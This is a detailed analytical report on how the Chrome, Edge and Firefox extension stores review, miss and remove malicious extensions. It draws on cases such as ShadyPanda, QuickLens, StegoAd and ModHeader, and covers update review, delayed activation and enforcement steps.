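A better explanation is that the studies count different extensions. In the earlier hypothetical store, reviewers rejected 965 of 1,000 malicious submissions and approved 35. Even if those 35 stay listed for 282 days or more, the median time listed for all 1,000 is zero. Google's researchers could count the 965 rejected submissions, but outsiders can only count extensions that appeared in the store. A crawler that visits once a day will also miss some of those that Google removes within hours. The two sets of figures come from different periods, so review may also have become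 slower. Together they suggest that Google stops most malware very quickly and takes a long time to find the rest.

Time in the store is also a poor measure of harm because it leaves out how many people use an extension. In *Did I Vet You Before?* the median removed extension had 12 users. If it stayed listed for 1,000 days, it would accumulate 12,000 days of use, while an extension with a million users would accumulate two million in two days. One cluster of 1,200 new-tab extensions lasted only two months but gathered over 150 million users. Google labeled almost all of them as minor policy violations. A store trying to reduce harm would look for popular harmful extensions first, but the researchers found no sign that Google's removals depended on popularity.

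### Google's figure of under 1%

Google was more reassuring in June 2024, writing on its security blog that less than 1% of all installs from the Chrome store that year had included malware.

The 1% figure is compatible with malware that stays listed for a year. Most installs are probably of well-known extensions, so a store could contain a lot of obscure malware and still keep it within 1% of installs. If people installed a billion extensions in a year, even 1% would be ten million installs. Tom's Guide's *Over 300 Chrome extensions found hijacking searches of 13.4 million users* covers more people than that.

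Google's figure was also bound to be incomplete because it could only include malware that Google had found by June 2024. If malware stayed listed as long in 2024 as in earlier years, more than half of the malicious versions released since January were still undetected. A count of installs also leaves out people who installed a harmless extension in 2022 and received a malicious update in 2024.

Hsu and colleagues' 280 million malware installations can't usefully be expressed as a share of the roughly 1.6 billion active users that all Chrome extensions had together in 2023. The result would be about 17%, but the installations accumulated over almost three years, while the user total is for a single moment.

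| Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|
| Google: under 1% | Installs that included malware Google had found | All Chrome store installs in early 2024 |
| Hsu and colleagues: 380 days (mean) | Days from last update to removal | Extensions removed for malware |
| *Did I Vet You Before?*: 282 days (median) | Days from release of the version to removal | Extensions labeled as malware |
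| Hsu and colleagues: 42% | Extensions still listed and never updated after disclosure | 184 extensions with known flaws |
| Hsu and colleagues: 346 million | Active users of each extension, added together | No total, and one person can count several times |

Only the 42% describes what happened after somebody had pointed out a problem.

### "Save Image as Type"

More recent evidence about delay comes from individual cases, and the length of the delay can depend heavily on the starting date. Save Image as Type, a Chrome extension with about a million users and a rating of 4.2 out of 5, let people save pictures from websites in the format they wanted. According to TechSpot, the original developer sold it between November 13 and 29, 2025, and by the end of that month it contained new code that earned the buyers commissions on purchases at shops such as Amazon and Adidas. 9to5Google's *Your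 favorite image-saving Chrome extension was scraping your data for cash* reports that the code could do this on at least 578 sites.

In mid-March 2026, Google removed the extension from the store and Chrome disabled it with a malware warning. Android Authority's *This popular Chrome extension just got flagged for malware* (2026) reports that someone had publicly flagged it about two weeks earlier. One Reddit user had at first blamed Best Buy's website because its links kept leading back to the home page. The malicious code was therefore in the store for about three and a half months, including about two weeks after the first known public warning. Google may have had even less time to respond, since a post on Reddit isn't a report to Google.

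News sites disagree about whether Microsoft removed the same extension from the Edge store more than a year before Google acted. Okemwa, in *Microsoft banned this malicious extension*, wrote that it did, and 9to5Google made a similar claim. TechSpot, citing the technology site XDA, reports that the Edge extension came from a different developer and did not contain the same malicious code. TechSpot's account fits the dates better, since the Chrome extension still belonged to its original developer a year before Google removed it. The confusion may have started with the date of the sale, which 9to5Google first gave as 2024 and later corrected to late 2025.

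TechSpot links the new code to a group known as Karma. The security researcher Wladimir Palant had documented that group's activity in late 2024 and early 2025, including many Chrome extensions with similar code, so Google could have searched every later update for code like it. That might have stopped the November update before it reached a million users, although the group could have rewritten its code to avoid a match.

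A published list of bad extensions is rarely complete. 7AI's *Threat Research Indicators & Rules* describes a campaign of 48 extensions for Chrome, Edge and Firefox, 14 of which Palant had already identified. The researcher who found the other 34 was looking for a color picker and became suspicious when one asked for permission to read every page.

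## How an approved extension changes after approval

When Google approved Home Currency 1.0, it approved a particular set of files, but a year later users may be running something quite different. The developer may have published a harmful update, or sold the extension to someone who did. An attacker may have taken over the developer's account. The extension may load content from a server whose owner can change it at any time, or contain code that does nothing until several days after installation.

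A new owner or a thief has to publish a new version to change the installed program, and all three main stores review new versions. But when a page changes on a server or a timer runs out, nobody submits a new version, so the store has nothing to review.

| What changes | Does anyone submit a new version? | Could update review catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| The developer publishes a harmful update | Yes | Yes, because the package contains the harmful code or the code that fetches it |
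| The extension gets a new owner | Only when the new owner publishes one | It can catch a harmful update but not the sale |
| A thief takes over the developer's account | Yes | Yes, although the update comes from the usual account |
| A server sends different content | No | No |
| Dormant code starts to run | No | Only if a later review finds code that an earlier one missed |

### Harmful updates by the original developer

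A group that researchers call ShadyPanda was behind the "sleeper" extensions that had earned Featured and Verified badges. The company Koi Security described the group's work in December 2025. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *ShadyPanda's Seven-Year Campaign Infects 4.3M Chrome and Edge Users*, five of the group's extensions, including Clean Master, operated normally from 2018 until mid-2024, when an update made them download and run JavaScript every hour. The new code logged the websites people visited and sent their browsing histories to the attackers. The Fox News columnist Knutsson points out that browsers installed the update automatically, without any action by users.

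The best figure for people who installed a well-behaved extension and later received a harmful update is about 300,000. Security Boulevard's *ShadyPanda’s Years-Long Browser Hack Infected 4.3 Million Users* (2025) attributes only that many of the 4.3 million infected users to Clean Master and the other four extensions. The remaining 4 million had installed five more Edge extensions from the same publisher that were part of a parallel spyware campaign. One of these, WeTab, had 3 million downloads.

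ShadyPanda had also run cruder schemes. In 2023 it used 145 extensions, disguised as wallpaper or productivity tools, to collect commissions on other people's purchases. By early 2024 it was redirecting searches and harvesting cookies. The stores removed many of these extensions within weeks. Those removals might have led to a closer look at Clean Master if anyone had known the same people were behind it.

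Koi blamed the stores for relying on "static analysis at submission, trust after approval, no ongoing monitoring". It added that static analysis, which examines code without running it, would not have caught Clean Master, an extension that had behaved well for five years. That is true of the early versions, which contained nothing for a reviewer to find. But the 2024 update had to contain code that downloaded and ran JavaScript, which Google bans, and a careful reviewer could have found that code.

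Koi's description of the stores is also too sweeping. Google says it reviews updates and periodically checks published extensions, and Microsoft says it scans published extensions continuously. The stronger criticism is that the update passed a review meant to stop it.

### Sale to a new owner

Developers often lose interest in an extension that still has users, and some sell it. The buyer also gets the extension's users, the permissions they have accepted, and their reviews. Save Image as Type became harmful after such a sale. A smaller case from early 2026 has clearer dates.

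The Hacker News reports that the developer of QuickLens, a Chrome extension for searching the screen with Google Lens, offered it for sale on a trading site in October 2025, two days after publishing it. On February 1, 2026, the store page showed a new owner. On February 17, the new owner released an update that kept the search function but weakened the security protections of the websites people visited. Every five minutes, the updated extension requested JavaScript from an outside server and ran it on every page. QuickLens had 7,000 users at the time.

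ShotBird, a second extension by the same developer, changed hands at about the same time and also turned malicious. It had only 800 users but had carried a Featured badge since January 2025. Researchers think the same attacker was behind both, since the servers and techniques were so similar.

Update review can catch harmful changes a buyer makes to an extension, but it can't stop the sale. In most cases it shouldn't, because a buyer may be the only person willing to maintain the extension. Google had 16 days' notice that QuickLens had a new owner, and could have used it to look more closely at the next update. Google lists new developers among the reasons for a closer examination but doesn't mention new owners, so outsiders can't tell whether a buyer counts as a new developer.

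John Tuckner of Annex Security, who analyzed QuickLens, said that the malicious code "never appears in the extension's source files". Someone who read the files would see only a function that creates image elements. That makes review harder, but the package still had to fetch text from a server, store it and put it where the browser would run it. A reviewer who traced the text through those steps could have worked out what it was for, even without knowing what the server would send.

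### Theft of a developer's account

Cyberhaven, which sells software to prevent data leaks, had a Chrome extension with about 400,000 users. On December 24, 2024, an employee received a fake Chrome store email warning that Google was about to remove the extension. The employee clicked a link in the email and, on a genuine Google page, gave an outside application permission to manage the company's extensions. The attackers used this permission to upload a harmful version. Google reviewed and approved that version, according to Cyberhaven.

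The harmful version stole cookies and login sessions, apparently to take over Facebook advertising accounts. Cyberhaven noticed it late on December 25 and removed it within an hour, after it had been available for about a day.

That is much faster than the three and a half months for Save Image as Type. Cyberhaven had an honest owner who was watching and wanted the attack to end. When a harmful update follows a sale, the new owner is best placed to notice it but has no reason to stop it, having written it.

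Google had already tried to make developers' accounts harder to steal. According to the news site Chrome Unboxed, developers who had not turned on two-factor authentication by August 2, 2021 could no longer publish or update extensions. With two-factor authentication, a thief needs a second proof of identity, such as a code from the developer's phone, as well as the password. The rule was sensible, but it did not help Cyberhaven, because the employee had authorized the attackers' application, so the attackers never had to log in.

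Update review could in principle have caught the new code. The developer's good record would not have helped reviewers spot it, because the upload came from the real company's own account. This supports Google's practice of putting every developer through the same review. Microsoft's priority queue favors extensions whose earlier submissions all passed, and a stolen extension could easily qualify. That does little harm if priority only shortens the wait, but it would help thieves if priority also meant less scrutiny.

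### Content from a server

Because Google bans downloaded code, the program its reviewers examine should be the one that runs. Google's *Troubleshooting Chrome Web Store violations* gives three common reasons for rejecting an extension under this rule:

- It loads a script file from an outside address.
- It downloads text and runs it as JavaScript.
- It contains an interpreter that carries out complex commands from a server, even if they arrive as data.

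The ban on interpreters closes a loophole. Without it, Home Currency's developer could write a general function that follows instructions such as "find the box labeled card number" and "send its contents to this address". Each instruction would be a line of data, but together they would amount to a program that Google had never seen.

The ban on running downloaded code means an attacker has to hide something in the package, where a reviewer has a chance of finding it. Without the ban, a developer could pass review with an almost empty package and send the real program the next day. But the browser doesn't block every way of running downloaded text, so people have to enforce part of the ban. In February 2026, Google approved a version of QuickLens that broke it.

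The ban does not cover ordinary data, and it could hardly do so, since Home Currency would be useless without current exchange rates. Microsoft's *Inside StegoAd* (2026) even advises developers to fetch data instead of code. This is good advice, but data can also decide which parts of a program run. Suppose Home Currency receives this file every morning:

```json
{ "EUR_USD": 1.08, "report_pages": false }
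```

If the developer changes `false` to `true`, the extension starts reporting every page its users visit. The package Google reviewed contained the code that sends the reports, but running the extension would not have revealed that code. After approval, the developer can make the change in seconds, for all users or only some, without submitting an update.

Sometimes a single web address is enough to change what an approved extension does. The Hacker News describes an extension that claimed to display colors. On installation, it fetched an address from a server and opened it, leading the user to a fake cryptocurrency wallet page that asked for the phrase or key that controls the user's money. The server sent no code, and the attacker could replace the address whenever the old page stopped working.

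StegoAd, the campaign behind the 119 extensions that Microsoft removed in June 2026, is a good test of the ban because it started before the stricter rules took full effect and survived them. Chrome's current extension platform, Manifest V3, restricts running downloaded text as code. Most extensions can also no longer alter web traffic with their own code, but they can give the browser a list of rules, such as one that blocks or redirects an address. According to Microsoft, the attackers replaced each function they had lost. Some of their extensions downloaded new lists of rules every 15 days. Although these rules were data, they changed what the browser did on every site by switching off protections that websites rely on.

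### Remote pages

An extension can also use a frame to show a web page from someone else's server, either inside its own window or on top of the page the user is reading. There are good reasons to allow this, since an extension for a chat service may display the service's website in a sidebar, and many extensions need a login page. The browser treats the frame's contents as a website rather than part of the extension, so the page can run its own JavaScript without breaking the ban.

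In February 2026, Malwarebytes' *How to find and remove credential-stealing Chrome extensions* reported on 30 Chrome extensions, with names such as AI Email Writer and Chat With Gemini, that researchers found stealing credentials from more than 260,000 users. The extensions showed a full-screen remote page that looked like the assistant. The page was not in the package, so the review that let the extensions into the store did not cover it.

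Update review could not have caught a change to this page, because the attackers could redesign it, add a login form or send different visitors to different versions without changing the extension Google had approved.

The first review could have shown that the extension did little more than display somebody else's website in a frame, and whose website it was. A framed page normally can't read the page underneath it, so an assistant that summarizes articles must include code in its package to pass the text along. A reviewer can see this code and ask whether the extension needs it. But an honest assistant contains the same code, so the reviewer still has to guess what the website's operators will do with the text.

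The attackers also published what was essentially one extension under many names, so that the rest could continue if Google removed one. Two extensions on Malwarebytes' list are called AI Sidebar, so users had to compare 32-letter identifiers to find out whether they had a harmful one.

### Delayed activation

Some extensions, including all of the StegoAd ones, are harmful from the day they are listed but don't behave that way at first. Each StegoAd extension did at least some of what it promised, such as blocking ads or translating text, which was enough to earn good reviews. In 2024 the harmful part waited three to five and a half days after installation, while newer versions waited 72 hours.

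Microsoft's report settles the dates that news reports had given differently. The roughly 2.6 million users belong to the period from March 2024 to April 2026, when the attackers hid code in images and fonts. The same attackers had been active since at least 2021. (The report mostly counts 119 extensions but gives 117 in two places.)

Someone who tests a StegoAd extension for an afternoon will see only the ad blocker. Testing for a week is better, but some versions acted in only 10% of browser sessions. If the sessions are independent, the probability of seeing anything harmful in *n* sessions after the delay has passed is

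$$1 - 0.9^n$$

A tester has a 10% chance of seeing the harmful code in one session and about a 65% chance in ten, and would need 22 sessions for a 90% chance. A store can run that many automatically, but not easily for every submission. StegoAd's servers also withheld the harmful code from browsers that did not look like those of real users, so a test could run for weeks and find nothing.

Reading the code is more promising, because the package contains the waiting mechanism from the start. The variant with the most users, about 350,000, received its harmful code later from a server, and Microsoft says that static analysis alone could not detect that code. But a reviewer could still find the code that counted the days, contacted the server and unpacked the response, and a legitimate ad blocker has little reason to do all three.

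ModHeader, which Google and Microsoft removed in July 2026, would have been easier to catch. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that version 7.0.18 contained all the code needed to collect the names of the websites people visited and send them to a server once a day. Although this function was inactive by default, researchers at the security company Stripe OLT found it, which suggests that a store reviewer with enough time could have found it too.

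An extension's behavior can also depend on how the user installed it. Windows Forum's *SleeperWidget Browser Extensions* (October 2026) reported that Microsoft had identified at least 250 listings whose tracking could start when someone installed them through an advertisement. A reviewer who installs such an extension directly may not see the tracking, however long the test lasts.

Dormant code activated by a timer needs no update, so update review may never catch it. If the developer does publish a new version, the reviewer can inspect the whole package again. But the store has already approved the dormant code, so a reviewer who concentrates on what is new will probably skip it.

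### Google's screening of updates

Google says that all submissions, including updates, go through the same review system. The cases above don't contradict that, because Google could have reviewed every one of these versions and still approved them.

Google (2024) described two steps for screening every extension before publication. Machine-learning systems look for possible violations and suspicious behavior, and then a member of staff examines the extension's images, descriptions and public policies. Google may examine the code more thoroughly depending on the results, so staff do not necessarily read the code of every extension.

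This is a particular weakness for updates. When Home Currency went from version 1.3 to 1.4, its pictures, description and privacy policy stayed the same. If Google followed the same steps for the update, the human reviewer had nothing new to look at, and only the review software could have detected a problem.

Nobody outside Google can calculate how often update review works, because most of the malicious updates it blocks aren't made public. Review could be very accurate and still miss cases like these. Suppose a store gets 20,000 updates a month, roughly as many as Mozilla did in 2020, and one in a thousand is malicious, which is a guess. If its review is as accurate as WebEval, it catches 96.5% of those 20 and approves 0.7 a month on average, or about eight a year. Those eight would be enough to get heavy news coverage if some of the extensions were popular.

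False alarms are the harder problem. At the 1% error rate assumed earlier for new extensions, the store rejects about 200 honest updates a month along with the 19 malicious ones, and the honest developers all have existing users waiting for those updates. This may be one reason stores hesitate to reject an update that looks only slightly odd.

A harmful update also does more damage than a harmful new extension, because it reaches people who have already installed the extension. A new extension starts with no users and may never have many. The attackers who took over Cyberhaven's extension could reach up to 400,000 people in a day.

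If Google's reviewers find a violation in an update, they may also re-review the published version and can take it down if it has the same problem. An attacker who submits a more harmful update therefore risks losing the extension that is already listed.

### Comparing successive versions

A reviewer can compare an update with the previous version, which isn't possible for a new extension. Home Currency has perhaps 5,000 lines of code. If version 1.4 differs from 1.3 in only 30 of them, a reviewer can read those 30 carefully and will notice that the extension now sends page addresses to a server it never contacted before.

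In *You've Changed*, Pantelaios, Nikiforakis and Kapravelos (2020) used code changes between versions to search for malicious extensions in a collection of 922,684 versions of Chrome extensions from a six-year period. They looked for extensions with unusual changes in their ratings, which can mean that something has angered users, and then identified the code changes that had made good extensions malicious. They described each of these changes by the browser functions it used and searched the rest of the collection for similar ones.

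A search that started with user complaints found 143 malicious extensions in 21 groups. Some stole browsing histories, while others inserted ads or took over the search engine. The search turned up similar cases that neither users nor Google had flagged. Because it starts with complaints, the method doesn't need a definition of malware in advance.

That is also its main weakness, because theft that users don't notice doesn't lower an extension's ratings. The second step helps somewhat, because a change that annoyed one extension's users can reveal the same change in another whose users noticed nothing. Attackers can also manipulate ratings, as StegoAd did when it used its victims' Firefox store accounts to give its own extensions five stars. The study does not show how many malicious updates the method missed.

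Comparing the browser functions an extension uses works better than comparing its text. Many developers minify their code, so a small correction can alter thousands of lines. Attackers also change names on purpose. About 66 StegoAd extensions shared one framework, but every variable and function name differed between variants. Microsoft found that it could recognize all the variants by their structure but not by fixed pieces of text.

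Old versions of an extension remain useful. The Hacker News mentions Palette Creator, an extension with over 100,000 users, whose previous version had contacted addresses linked to a known browser-hijacking campaign. Someone who checked only the current version could have missed the connection.

But version comparison can't expose an extension that was harmful from its first version, because there is no clean version to compare it with. It also can't detect a change made on a server. An attacker can also spread a change over several updates, for example by adding a connection to a server in March for a harmless reason and using it to send page addresses in June. A reviewer who compares each version only with the previous one might accept both updates.

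### The disclosure rule of July 2026

On July 1, 2026, Google announced that developers must tell users if their handling of data changes after installation. This was one of several changes to the Chrome Web Store's privacy rules, which Google began to enforce on August 1 (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). Extensions must also prominently disclose all the data they collect, and may collect only what is strictly necessary for their stated purpose.

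The rule fills a gap in Google's guidance for developers, which treats a prominent notice on the store page as sufficient disclosure for data collection. That notice informs people who are about to install an extension, but the 40,000 users of Home Currency have no reason to visit its store page again. Under the new rule, the developer has to inform them too. Google's announcement doesn't specify how, so a developer might open a page that explains the change or try to comply with just a line in the settings.

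Nobody who steals data will announce it, so the rule would not have warned the users of QuickLens or Cyberhaven. It may still make enforcement easier, because Google doesn't have to prove the developer's intent, only that an extension's data handling changed and the developer didn't tell users.

The rule will probably make the most difference for honest developers and for buyers who want to earn money from an extension legally. A buyer of Home Currency could not make version 1.4 acceptable by disclosing that it records every page someone visits, because converting prices doesn't require that record. But if the buyer moved the conversion from the user's computer to a server, the extension would have to send the prices and the name of the shop there. Google might allow this, since it may well be necessary for the new design. The buyer would have to tell users about the change, and those who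 liked the extension because everything stayed on their own computer could decide whether to keep it.

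## Removing a listing and disabling installed copies

Once Google decides that Home Currency 1.4 breaks its rules, it can delist the extension, disable the installed copies or suspend the developer's account, which keeps the developer from publishing anything else. It can take any of these steps without the others.

Removing a listing and disabling installed copies can happen far apart, as they did when Google retired Manifest V2, its older extension platform. According to Google's *Manifest V2 support timeline*, by July 24, 2025 Chrome had disabled these extensions for all users, who could no longer turn them back on. Google removed the last of them from the store on August 31, 2026, so for 13 months it listed extensions that an up-to-date Chrome would not run. With harmful extensions, installed copies often keep running after the listing is removed.

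### Google's enforcement steps

Google has four main responses to a violation, depending on how serious it is and whether the version is already public.

| Response | What the developer hears | Store page | Installed copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejection of a submission | Which policy it broke and how to appeal | Unchanged | Keep running |
| Warning about a minor violation | What to fix, typically within 7 to 30 days | Unchanged and open to new users | Keep running |
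| Takedown | Which policy it broke and how to appeal | Gone | Keep running for several weeks, then Chrome disables them unless the developer has fixed the problem; users can turn them back on |
| Malware or other extreme violation | No notice of the removal | Gone | Chrome disables them all, and users can't turn them back on |

Users get no notice of a rejection or a warning. After a takedown, Chrome notifies them only when it disables the extension, and tells them that the extension violates store policy. After a malware verdict, Chrome tells them that it found malware. Google also uses the malware procedure for deception designed to evade review and for repeated severe violations, and in the worst cases it permanently suspends the developer's account.

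Together, the steps can take a long time. If Google found a minor violation in Home Currency on March 1, gave the developer 30 days to fix it and then waited another four weeks to disable installed copies, those copies would keep running until April 28. That delay is reasonable for a missing privacy statement, and it gives an honest developer time to fix the extension before anyone loses it.

A delay of several weeks is much too long for version 1.4, which sends out the address of every page its users visit. Google would probably remove that version from the store immediately, but if it treated the tracking as an ordinary policy violation, installed copies would still run for several weeks. If 40,000 users each visited 100 pages a day, the developer's server would receive another 112 million addresses in four weeks. A malware verdict would disable the installed copies at once, so the label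 Google chooses can matter more to existing users than how quickly it removes the listing.

### Blocking in Firefox and Edge

Mozilla also treats the store page and the installed copies separately. If a reviewer rejects the latest version of an extension, the Firefox store goes back to showing an earlier public version, or removes the page if there isn't one. Existing users notice nothing and can carry on as before, according to Mozilla's *What does review rejection mean to users?*

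To stop installed copies, Mozilla has to block the extension. A hard block disables it with no user override, while a soft block lets users confirm that they want to run it anyway. Under Mozilla's design requirements, a soft block also prevents new installations of the blocked version and lets existing copies update automatically to a newer version that Mozilla has approved. This suits an extension with a security flaw, because users can get the corrected version without doing anything.

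Mozilla's *AMO Blocklist* describes how the blocks reach users. The store's server turns its records into Bloom filters, which hold a long list compactly so that a program can quickly check whether an item is on it. The server then uploads the filters to a service that supplies Firefox with settings. Mozilla can block one version of an extension without blocking the others.

Mozilla's *Add-ons Blocking Process* reserves blocks for extensions that appear to break policy on purpose, contain critical security flaws, compromise privacy or severely circumvent users' consent. Mozilla weighs the risk against the user's choice to install the extension, and in unclear cases it will "err on the side of security". If it thinks the developer can fix the problem, it may contact them first and allow three days for a reply. More commonly it blocks the extension without doing so, because the violation looks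 deliberate or is severe enough to warrant an immediate block.

Anyone except an extension's developer can ask Mozilla to block it. The exception is odd, because a company whose account had been hijacked, as Cyberhaven's was on Chrome, would have good reason to ask. Mozilla could still block the extension without a request.

Microsoft Edge can evidently disable installed copies too, because Smith's *ModHeader Malware Warning* gives instructions for people whose browser had done so. But Microsoft publishes no reasons for its removals, so it's harder to tell which violations lead Edge to disable installed copies and how quickly.

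### ModHeader's remaining users

ModHeader, a tool for changing the headers a browser sends and receives with web pages, disappeared from the Edge store on July 3, 2026 and from the Chrome store on July 10. SC Media reported that people who already had it "remain at risk" and should remove it to prevent further data theft. Similar warnings follow many removals. For example, ThaiCERT's *17 Malicious Browser Extensions Discovered, Over 840,000 Installations Linked to Data-Stealing Malware* warned about the GhostPoster extensions after all three stores had removed them.

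For Chrome users, whether the warning about ModHeader is true depends on how Google classified the extension. If Google classified it as malware, Chrome disabled all installed copies and users could not turn them back on. If the removal was an ordinary takedown, the copies could have kept running for several weeks before Chrome disabled them, and users could then have re-enabled them.

A malware verdict seems more likely, though the evidence is thin. OffSeq, relaying a Reddit post in *1.6 Million combined installs famous extension ModHeader*, says Google flagged the extension as malware. Smith also addresses users whose browsers had disabled it or marked it as malware.

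The best account of what the extension could do is *Hidden Exfiltration Capability Discovered in a Trusted, 900,000-User Chrome Web store Extension* (Kelly, Moor and colleagues at Stripe OLT, 2026). The researchers examined version 7.0.18 on July 6, when it was still in the Chrome store. They checked its main files against Google's digital signature, which showed that they had the official extension.

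ModHeader's dormant code could record and encrypt the names of up to 1,000 websites for each user. It would do so only if the user's browser was on a list, and in version 7.0.18 that list was empty. Kelly and colleagues saw no browsing history leave the browser. ThaiCERT's *Google and Microsoft Remove ModHeader Extension After Hidden Code Found* (2026) also reports no evidence that data was sent, so SC Media was wrong to warn of "further" theft.

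The developer could switch on the collector only by publishing a new version with the list filled in. After the delisting, that version would have had to pass Google's review before reaching anyone. Delisting therefore made the most serious danger much less likely, even for people whose copies were still running.

Some of ModHeader's other tracking was already active. It contacted an advertising company's server whenever someone installed, updated or removed it, and it stored records of web requests on the user's computer. Disabling the extension doesn't delete those records. Smith points out that request headers can contain login tokens, and advises developers who used ModHeader with sensitive accounts to consider replacing their tokens.

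Other extensions can also leave users at risk after being disabled as malware, because of data they have already saved or sent. After Chrome disabled Save Image as Type, experts advised users to clear website data as well, according to Particle News' *Google pulls popular Chrome extension over stealth affiliate fraud scheme*. If an extension has already stolen a login token, the thief still has a copy after the extension is disabled.

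### Malware removed from Chrome and left on Edge

When Google labels an extension as malware, Chrome disables it, but this has no automatic effect on the same extension in Microsoft's store. Chaudhry and colleagues compared the two stores from June 2022 to March 2025 to see what happened to such extensions, starting with Google's published reasons for removal.

| Google's published reason | Share | Extensions removed |
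|---|---:|---:|
| None | 71.6% | 154,848 |
| Malware | 3.0% | 6,382 |
| Policy violation | 9.6% | 20,816 |
| Potentially unwanted software | 15.8% | 34,253 |
| All removals | 100% | 216,299 |

"Potentially unwanted software" means an extension that does things it doesn't advertise. The first row includes extensions that developers withdrew themselves, so the total is not a count of Google's enforcement actions. That row may also include some malware, since Google sometimes adds or changes a reason long after the removal.

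ChromeStats had matched roughly 6,000 extensions across the Chrome and Edge stores. Of these, 63 had been removed from the Chrome store for malware. Their Edge counterparts were also gone in 26 cases and still active in 37. Those 37 were not necessarily malicious, because a developer can publish different code in the two stores, even under the same version number.

The researchers therefore compared the code. Including extensions that Google had since let back in, they had 586 pairs of Chrome and Edge versions to check. An ordinary text comparison found any similarity in only 196 of them, largely because developers had minified the two packages separately, which gave the same variables different names. So the researchers converted each program into a tree that represents its structure, removed the names, and calculated the smallest number of changes that would turn one tree into the other.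 For trees with $s_1$ and $s_2$ nodes and a distance of $d$ changes, the similarity score is

$$\left\lfloor 100 \times \frac{s_1+s_2-d}{s_1+s_2+d} \right\rfloor$$

Two trees of 1,000 nodes each that differ by 40 changes score 96. The researchers manually checked pairs that scored above 95 on this or a related measure and in which Google had removed the Chrome version for malware but the Edge version had not been removed. (Where the exact score took too long to calculate, they used the highest score the pair could have.) This left 28 extensions. They read the code, installed the extensions and tried to trigger the harmful behavior. They confirmed that 13 of the Edge extensions, with about 150,500 users in total, were malicious.

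On average, the 13 stayed in the Edge store for 480 days after Google had removed their Chrome counterparts. Eleven were still there in March 2025, and the average for those was 551 days. Eight remained undetected until the researchers prepared their report in December 2025, with an average of 638 days. If all these averages run to the same end date, the two extensions that had gone by March 2025 had lasted an average of

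$$\frac{13 \times 480 - 11 \times 551}{2} \approx 90 \text{ days}$$

So Microsoft's store lost some of this malware within months and kept the rest for well over a year.

One of the eight was a screen recorder advertised to "privacy-conscious users". Every two days it collected the browser's cookies and sent the Facebook ones to an outside server. Google removed the Chrome version on August 29, 2024. Soon afterwards, the developer updated the Edge version twice with only small changes to the malicious code, and that version stayed in the Edge store for another 474 days.

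The researchers reported seven of the eight to Microsoft on December 16, 2025. The developer of the eighth had already removed the malicious code. Microsoft removed three that day, including the screen recorder, and two more the next day. These five had 56,055 users in total. The study gives no removal date for the other two.

Microsoft therefore needed about a day to judge most of these extensions once someone had told it about them. Finding them took longer, even though Microsoft could have used Google's public removal labels to do so. Following up those labels would have taken little work, since there were 63 matched extensions over 33 months, or about two a month.

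Seven reports are a small sample, and they came from researchers who had already confirmed the malware. A vague complaint from a user would probably take longer to check. The study also doesn't support automatically removing an extension from Edge whenever Google labels its Chrome counterpart as malware. The researchers confirmed malware in fewer than half of the 28 closest matches, and in seven cases they couldn't clearly identify it in the Chrome version either. A malware verdict in one store is a good reason to promptly re-review the extension's counterpart in the other.

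The true number of such extensions is probably higher, because ChromeStats matches extensions partly by name, and malware developers tend to vary names between the two stores more than other developers do. Google could also learn from Microsoft, which removed ModHeader three days before Kelly and colleagues downloaded it from the Chrome store.

### Extensions that come back

Researchers at Google had earlier reported that removal for malware was permanent, but Chaudhry and colleagues found 104 Chrome extensions that came back after such a removal. Some may have been legitimate extensions that Google had misjudged, and others may have returned without the harmful code, but the labels don't distinguish between these cases.

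Store removals can also be hard to interpret. Unblock Youku left the store and returned several times between November 2022 and July 2024 without a new version. It then came back with an update and disappeared again in July 2024 with no published reason. In March 2025 Google gave malware as the reason, although the extension had not returned or changed since. For 21 of the 104 extensions, the reason changed even though Google had removed the extension only once.

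On some days, Chrome's store also loses hundreds of extensions and regains a similar number shortly afterwards. Chaudhry and colleagues suggest that developers may have fixed their extensions quickly to meet new rules, or that Google may have reversed a policy. They found no comparable pattern on Edge.

Google removed Urban VPN Proxy, Urban Browser Guard and Urban Ad Blocker from the Chrome store for collecting people's conversations with chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The Hacker News reports that after researchers exposed this on December 15, 2025, the developer published harmless versions in January 2026, and all three extensions returned to the store. If the new versions really had stopped collecting conversations, letting them back in was consistent with Google's rules.

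The privacy rules that Walton announced in July 2026 would now forbid the original chat collection even if the developer disclosed it, because a VPN doesn't need to read a user's chats to route traffic. The rules will help only if Google notices when a later version starts collecting chats again.

An extension can return to the store after Google removes it. AI Sidebar with DeepSeek AI had more than 300,000 installs and a rating of 4.6 when Google removed it on January 14, 2026, also for stealing conversations. Later data from Netskope showed that it was back in the store within two weeks and that the developer released updates from February to June. The last clean version was available for about five and a half weeks, not two as Netskope had first reported, before the version with the advertising links replaced it on July 31.

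The harmful update added only 21 lines to one file. A reviewer who compared it with the previous version would have seen code that opened an outside link after every update, and comments explaining how it worked. The store page also listed the developer as DeepSeek AI, which SecurityWeek's *Extension Banned for Stealing AI Chats Returns to Chrome Store* describes as false. The extension's files named a company called Extchange.com.

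Netskope reported the extension to Google before publishing its findings on August 11. Six days later the developer released another version with a new advertising link, and on August 25 the extension was still in the store with 200,000 users. Google therefore took at least two weeks to act on a detailed report, while Microsoft had dealt with most of Chaudhry and colleagues' reports in a day. Unwanted advertising is less serious than stolen cookies, which may explain part of the difference. Even so, the delay sometimes comes after a harmful extension has been found.

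It's also unclear what happened to the original installations in January. Netskope refers to a "surviving install base" that kept receiving updates, which would be surprising if Chrome had permanently disabled every copy. Google may have treated the theft as an ordinary violation, or it may have lifted the block when it let the extension back into the store.

### Notice and appeal

Google gives developers no details about malware verdicts because it wants to limit further harm to users. This makes sense when the developer is an attacker. If Google revealed that it had detected a particular connection to a server, the attacker could change it and resubmit the extension from another account.

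Telling the developer nothing protects less than it seems to, because an attacker quickly learns about the removal anyway when the store page disappears and Chrome tells users that it found malware. It is useful for Google to keep its detection method secret, but it could do that and still tell the developer which version it removed and what kind of harm it found.

An honest developer may urgently need that much. A company whose account has been stolen might first hear about it from its users, and would then have to work out which version was harmful. Google's verdicts can also be wrong, or at least hard to understand. *Did I Vet You Before?* and the comparison of Chrome and Edge both report that researchers couldn't confirm some of Google's malware labels.

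Since January 2025, developers have been able to appeal each violation only once (Soares, 2025, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). In April 2026, Google began letting them appeal from their developer dashboard, which fills in the details of the violation automatically. A developer whose account is suspended must resolve or appeal the suspension before appealing about individual extensions (Google, 2026, *Chrome Web Store*).

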